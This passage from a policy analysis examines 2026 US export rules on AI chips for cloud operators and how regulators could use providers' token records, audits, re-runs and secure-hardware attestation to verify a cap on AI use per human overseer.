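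A customer can also split its business between operators. If two unconnected operators each rent it 500 H100s, neither exceeds the threshold, although the customer has 1,000. This hampers training, which needs fast connections between chips, but hardly matters for inference. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Chinese developers may respond to the rule by training at home and running inference abroad. If they did, they could spread that inference over many small contracts, so this kind of threshold would probably restrict training more than the decisions finished models make.

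### Owners, smugglers and the Bureau's authority

To apply the headquarters test, exporters and data centres have to trace who owns their customers. The Bureau expects them to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the restricted countries, which is broader than checking where the parent company has its head office. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) gave exporters similar advice in June, including a check of ultimate beneficial owners. A company with Chinese founders, a head office in Singapore and investors in several countries may be hard to classify. The operator has to judge such cases itself and could lose its supply of chips if it makes a mistake.

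The Bureau's authority to regulate remote access at all is also disputed. According to Wiley Rein, the Bureau decided in 2009 that export rules didn't cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. Gear Live reports that an attorney quoted in Tom's Hardware argued that the Commerce Department has traditionally regulated goods in transit, and that a remote login isn't a shipment. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate hadn't voted on its version by the summer.

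The rule partly avoids the problem by requiring the licence for the chips rather than for remote access to them. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the Bureau's earlier position but does not completely reverse it. Morrison Foerster objects to the rule's statements about the legal status of data centres that previously gave Chinese companies remote access, and calls those statements contestable.

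Enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million chips. They cite trade data in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. They acknowledge that accounting explains part of the gap, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

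The rule also leaves a gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in the country aren't exports, so they don't need a licence.

Yet the rule had a large effect within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Part of this response may be due to another provision, which requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts US-owned companies. AIAIAI.FYI estimates that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. The Bureau can have this effect without inspecting every data centre because operators need more chips from the same few suppliers. A regulator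 overseeing how much a bank delegates to AI would have less leverage if the bank already had all the computing power it wanted.

### Earlier plans to identify cloud customers

In the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, written before the rule, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed a broader role for cloud providers. Providers would keep records for regulators, verify what customers say about their work and act against those who break the rules. The researchers argued that providers could do much of this without reading confidential data. Providers can use information they mostly already have to tell how much compute a customer used and whether the work was large-scale training or inference. Unlike TPP, this information would measure actual use.

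In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad.

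Customer identification is still a condition for buying chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on exports to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants must describe how the buyer will identify its own customers and prevent prohibited users from getting remote access. They must also list any intended cloud users in certain countries, including China and Cuba.

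A still closer precedent for a cap per customer was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exemption for small buyers, which let each customer receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year from all suppliers combined. According to an article on JD Supra, the customer had to sign a certificate before using the exemption and tell the Bureau when it reached the limit. The customer therefore had to add up its own purchases, and splitting an order between suppliers would not have raised the limit. The Trump administration never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

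### How much compute cloud providers could meter

Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million H100s, enough for some 21,000 blocks of the size that counts as significant under the rule. According to Epoch's data, five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own more than 60% of it, the equivalent of around 10 million H100s. This concentration makes reporting much more practical than it would be if thousands of firms owned the chips.

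Not all of these chips are for rent. Meta has mainly used its chips for its own products. If it owns a tenth of the world total, the other four companies hold about half. Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s, another tenth of the world total, which leaves at most about 40% for outside customers and the four companies' other internal work. Specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave would add to that share. As a rough estimate, a regulator with access to every large US provider's records could see about half of the world's AI compute.

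A cloud provider's records don't always show who uses its computing power to make decisions. They may show only that OpenAI rented 100,000 chips, not which banks and hospitals buy tokens from OpenAI. OpenAI would have to report those customers' use separately.

### A customer with a stated number of overseers

If the law replaced the headquarters test with one based on the number of accountable overseers, computing power at the export threshold would be enough for about 6,500 overseers. This uses the example allowance of 10¹⁹ FLOP a day per overseer, which is equivalent to about 1,850 TPP running at peak speed around the clock.

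A cap on capacity would be wasteful at this scale. A hospital needs enough chips for its busiest hour but might use a tenth of their capacity on average. Each of its overseers would be responsible for 100 decisions a day instead of 1,000, while a firm that kept its chips busy all night could make 1,000 per overseer. For most customers, the regulator would do better to limit the compute or tokens they use, even though these are harder to verify than capacity.

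The number of overseers would be harder to check than the location of a headquarters. A company rarely moves its head office, and outsiders can find the address, but a cloud provider can't tell real overseers from nominal ones. The customer would have to certify the number itself, and a labour inspectorate or auditor could compare the names with payroll records. The knowledge standard could still apply to the provider, which wouldn't have to investigate every customer but would be liable if it accepted a claim of 400 overseers from a company with 30 employees.

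Adding up a firm's use across several clouds would require a central record or a customer that reports honestly. A firm with 200 overseers and a daily limit of 50 million tokens per overseer may use 10 billion tokens a day. If it reports the same 200 overseers to each of three providers, and each provider checks only its own sales, the firm can use 30 billion. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this by making the customer report its total. A regulator could check that total the way tax authorities check interest income, by giving each firm an identification number and having every provider report the firm's use under that number.

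The regulator could then compare a firm's combined use with one certified list of overseers. It would also have to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one customer, or prevent them from listing the same people more than once. Providers would already have some of the information needed, because the export rule requires them to trace each customer's ultimate parent company.

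## What cloud providers' usage records can prove

A regulator needs figures for a firm's AI use to compare that use with a certified list of overseers. Cloud providers already produce these figures because they charge by the token, and the 2026 export rule gives them another reason to know who their customers are. But they designed these records for billing, where customers who think a count is too high will complain. A customer under a cap would have no reason to complain about a count that is too low.

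### One request through the meter

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one request to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which solved a word problem about a ship. The model read 130 input tokens, none of them from the cache, and wrote 2,950 output tokens. The answer took up 326 of these, and the other 2,624 were reasoning tokens, which the customer paid for but couldn't see. Under a cap of 50 million tokens a day, one overseer could be responsible for about 16,000 such requests a day, or about 110,000 if the law didn't count reasoning tokens.

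Ansari describes other traces that a request leaves in the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The provider charges the tokens to an account, which belongs to an organisation and often to a particular project within it. It also rejects requests that exceed a rate limit. Anthropic's first tier of customers may send 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth tier up to 10 million. A first-tier customer who used the full limit around the clock would send 43 million tokens a day, which is close to the example cap for one overseer. A fourth-tier customer would send 14.4 billion, which would need 288 overseers.

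Finally, providers keep logs to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default, and Google for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. OpenAI also lets some customers opt out of having their content stored. An annual inspection would therefore find the invoices but little of the text, because most of it would have been deleted or never stored.

To enforce a cap with these records, a regulator would have to establish four things:

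- The token counts are correct.
- No use is missing.
- The use belongs to the overseer whom the firm has named.
- The totals from different providers add up.

### Ready for billing, less ready for inspection

Ansari's study, published in September 2026, is the most detailed assessment of what providers could do. It rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already runs the underlying technology. "Near-term" means two to three years of further work, "requires R&D" means five to ten, and "speculative" means the method exists only as an idea.

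Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are currently deployable, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative. These ratings cover whether the technology exists, not whether an inspector could trust the result, so Ansari also rates each mechanism against opponents with different roles, skill levels and resources. In the table, "users" are those who send requests to a model, and "deployers" are those who run the model or build a service on it. Where a cell has three ratings, they apply to opponents of low, medium and high capability.

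| Mechanism | Readiness | Against users | Against deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Currently deployable | Adequate at every level | Inadequate, partial, inadequate |
| Accounting for reasoning and cached tokens | Currently deployable | Adequate at every level | Partial, partial, inadequate |
| Account identity and request tracing | Currently deployable | Adequate, partial, inadequate | Adequate, partial, inadequate |
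| Rate limits | Currently deployable | Adequate, partial, partial | Adequate, partial, partial |
| Secure hardware attestation | Near-term | Not applicable | Partial, adequate, partial |

Token accounting works well against users, who can't alter the provider's meter, but badly against deployers, who may own it. Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which can run models on its own machines, and the other three offer only partial protection. This is a serious gap for a cap on delegation, since governments are among the organisations it is meant to restrain.

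The weakest part of the study is its ratings of how well each mechanism works against different opponents. It rates token accounting as inadequate against a deployer of low capability but partly effective against a stronger one, and it is hard to see why a stronger opponent would be easier to catch. Ansari alone assigned these ratings. A second rater did check the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, a single changed rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

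Ansari also searched the providers' documents by keyword rather than reading them in full. Amazon's alone run to about 4,800 pages. This limitation matters little for token accounting, because any customer can see the token counts returned with each answer.

### Auditing the count

A provider that charges by the token earns more if it reports more tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers can't check the number even when they can see the whole text, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, while the provider reports four. Publishing the model's probabilities for each possible next token would make false reports harder but not impossible. In tests with a small Llama model, a provider could still overcharge by 0.3% to 11%, depending on the model's settings.

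Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if a provider's bill is the sum of a price for each token, only prices based on the characters in the text remove this incentive. A cap could also count characters instead of tokens, but that would help only with text that someone outside the company can see.

Under a cap, undercounting would be the bigger problem. If the law required the same number on the bill and in the report to the regulator, a provider that undercounted would lose revenue unless it charged more per token. A provider that halved the count and doubled the price per token would send the same bill, and its customer could use twice as many tokens without exceeding the cap. The regulator would therefore have to watch prices as well.

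Existing audits mostly look for counts that are too high. In the design that Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose, an independent auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need for that text. The auditor then updates a score, which starts at 1:

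new score = old score × (1 + weight × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero and the score has no tendency to rise. An honest provider's score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor flags any provider whose score does. If a provider overcounts every answer by two tokens and the weight is 0.05, the score grows by 10% with each answer and passes 20 at the 32nd. In experiments with real models, the audit caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers. A regulator enforcing a cap would need a version that also detects undercounting.

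To use this method, the auditor needs access to the text and the model's probabilities. The probabilities are available for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to disclose them.

### Counting tokens nobody outside can see

Reasoning tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer by ten to one or more, and providers hide them partly so that competitors can't train models on them. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to count them without revealing the text. The provider turns each reasoning token into a list of numbers (an embedding) and combines the embeddings into a single code that it can't change without the auditor noticing. The auditor asks for a random sample of the embeddings, checks it against the code, and tests whether the hidden reasoning is relevant to the answer.

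This system detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts while exposing less than 40% of the embeddings and less than 4% of the tokens. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected about 40% of cases. But checking a sample of the tokens a provider submitted can't reveal any it left out, and a cap would encourage providers to leave tokens out.

Wang and colleagues take a simpler approach and train a model to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. In the best result they highlight, about 64% of predictions came within 33% of the true number. That is too imprecise to check a single request, but errors would partly cancel out over thousands of requests unless the predictions were consistently too high or too low. The method could in principle expose undercounting because it doesn't start from the provider's list of tokens.

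An auditor who trained the predictor on the provider's data would still depend on the provider's honesty. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that no audit can guarantee a count if its evidence comes from the audited company. The position paper *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) adds that providers of agents could also overstate how many calls an agent made. A regulator who counted calls instead of tokens would therefore need to audit the call counts too.

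### Running a sample again

An auditor with a copy of the model can check the work itself, most obviously by running the same prompt again and comparing the answers. But identical runs don't always give identical results. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers. Tiny rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic can make the model choose a different word, and the rest of the text may then change.

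*DiFR* therefore tests whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the original output. In one version, the provider also supplies a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Given one two-token output from a model and one from a cheaper copy that stored its numbers in 4 bits, this version would pick out the copy more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing which model ran would be useful for a compute cap because the FLOP per token depends on the model's active parameters.

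Re-running one request in 1,000 to check a provider's records adds about 0.1% to the computation. If 1% of the records were false and the test recognised every false one, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one, however many requests the provider handled.

Research on preventing model theft has produced similar checks. Someone who had broken into a provider's servers might smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes running the checks on a separate server so that they don't slow down the machines that answer customers. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what could otherwise leak, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about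 one day.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces about 100 false alarms in a million checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this by accumulating evidence in a running score, much like the token audit. An inspector can check the score after every answer, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance. The method missed some very slow leaks over 250 answers. Metering tokens is easier because a regulator can tolerate a small error in a total of 50 million tokens, while even a small leak can contain a password.

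All these checks require the prompt and a trusted copy of the model. For customers who don't allow storage of their text, the provider would have to select and save the sample when the request arrives. Re-running recorded requests also can't uncover requests the provider never recorded.

### Signed receipts from secure hardware

Hoque and colleagues regard direct measurement as the strongest remedy. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip or server that the machine's owner can't secretly change. When software loads there, the hardware calculates a code that identifies it and signs the code with a key the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. An auditor can check the signature and confirm that the machine is running an approved version.

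A small metering program running in a secure environment could count the tokens of each request and sign a receipt. For visible text, the receipt would establish how many tokens the provider had processed. Hidden reasoning is harder to verify, because a correct count of the text submitted to the program doesn't prove that the model wrote that text while answering the request. To prove that, the provider would have to run the model itself in the secure environment or produce a mathematical proof of the computation.

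Ansari rates attested inference as near-term. Google and Amazon already rent out secure environments, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support them, but none of the four providers offers attestation to customers who call a model over the internet. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology. Mathematical proofs of inference still require R&D, because producing one for a leading model would take orders of magnitude too much time and computation for commercial use. Hoque and colleagues add that nobody has settled what secure metering would cost at scale, and that auditors would have to trust the chip makers.

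### Missing use and shared accounts

Even a perfect receipt covers only one request. To find out whether a provider has left requests out, a regulator could compare the token total it reports with the number its chips could process. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10,000 H100s could process between 216 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens a day at 5% to 30% of their peak speed, the range Epoch AI assumed. If a provider processed 1.2 trillion tokens and reported 300 billion, its report would still fall within that range. The check would catch only very large omissions unless inspectors could also measure how busy the chips were.

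Payments are a better check on customers. A firm's accounts list what it paid to each AI company, so an auditor could look for AI companies that were paid but sent no report. This wouldn't reveal use on the firm's own computers, which may leave no record except the purchase of chips.

Usage records also show which account made a request, but not who oversees the AI system that made it. A bank could create a project for each overseer and give each AI system the access key for its overseer's project. Some providers already let customers set spending limits for parts of their organisation, so they could probably add a token limit for each project. But an overseer's colleague could use the same key without the provider knowing. If the bank bought its loan software from another company, that company would have to attach the bank's identity to each request or report the bank's use itself.

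Adding up several providers' reports takes some care because cached input isn't always reported the same way. Anthropic lists it in separate fields, whereas OpenAI includes it in the prompt total, with a breakdown. Adding the main input figures from both could therefore leave out Anthropic's cached tokens but include OpenAI's. For the earlier example of a 20-step agent, that could change the count tenfold. A common reporting form would easily fix this once the law specifies which tokens count.

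### The same record for a decision and a draft

The problem about the ship used 3,080 tokens. An AI system's refusal of a customer's refund could produce the same usage record, as could a draft reply that an employee rewrites or a programmer's test with invented data. Only the refusal is a decision that needs an overseer. These uses differ in what happens to the output after it leaves the provider, which the meter doesn't record.

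Technical data about the request would help only a little. Ansari describes classifying work by recording which parts of a model each request activates. This could separate programming from looking up facts, but a refund decision and a draft about a refund would probably look much the same. The method is rated near-term, but none of the four providers offers it.

Tool calls are more informative, because an agent that calls a refund program is probably doing more than drafting. Anthropic and Google already attach signatures to parts of their models' work so that they can recognise it as genuine. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms, and this one has the best record, with no rating of "inadequate" against any opponent, although outsiders can't yet verify the signatures. If the signatures are developed further, a regulator could count signed calls to programs that pay money or close accounts. However,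 the customer's software carries out many of these calls and may ask a person first, so the count would include some decisions that humans made.

Customers could also label each project as decisions, drafts or tests. A firm near its cap would be tempted to label its decisions as drafts, so someone would have to check the labels against the projects' content.

### Reading requests or reporting totals

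Inspecting content would give the best evidence, but requests can contain medical histories, legal advice and trade secrets. Ansari thinks monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would permit monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. Providers already screen some content for abuse, but a government programme that sorted every request by purpose would go much further.

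An AI classifier could sort requests inside the provider's system and report only the totals for each category. No official would read the requests, and attestation could confirm that the approved classifier had run. The classifier would still make mistakes, and often couldn't tell from a request whether a person would review the answer.

The least intrusive option is to report only the number of tokens for each customer, project and day. Even these totals can reveal business information, since the data services company in Guizhou used a steady number of tokens per order and a competitor who saw its daily totals could have estimated its orders. Monthly totals would reveal less, but they could hide days on which an overseer was far above the limit. A provider could instead report only whether a customer had exceeded its cap, but this works only if the customer has no other provider.

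When a customer uses several providers, a public body could add up the totals and keep them confidential. If a bank's total per overseer looked unusually high, an inspector could ask the bank, not its provider, for a sample of loan files and the number of loans its AI system had decided. US banks already have to give reasons when they refuse a loan, so much of this material should exist. The regulator could also divide the loan project's tokens by the number of loans to get an actual figure for tokens per decision.
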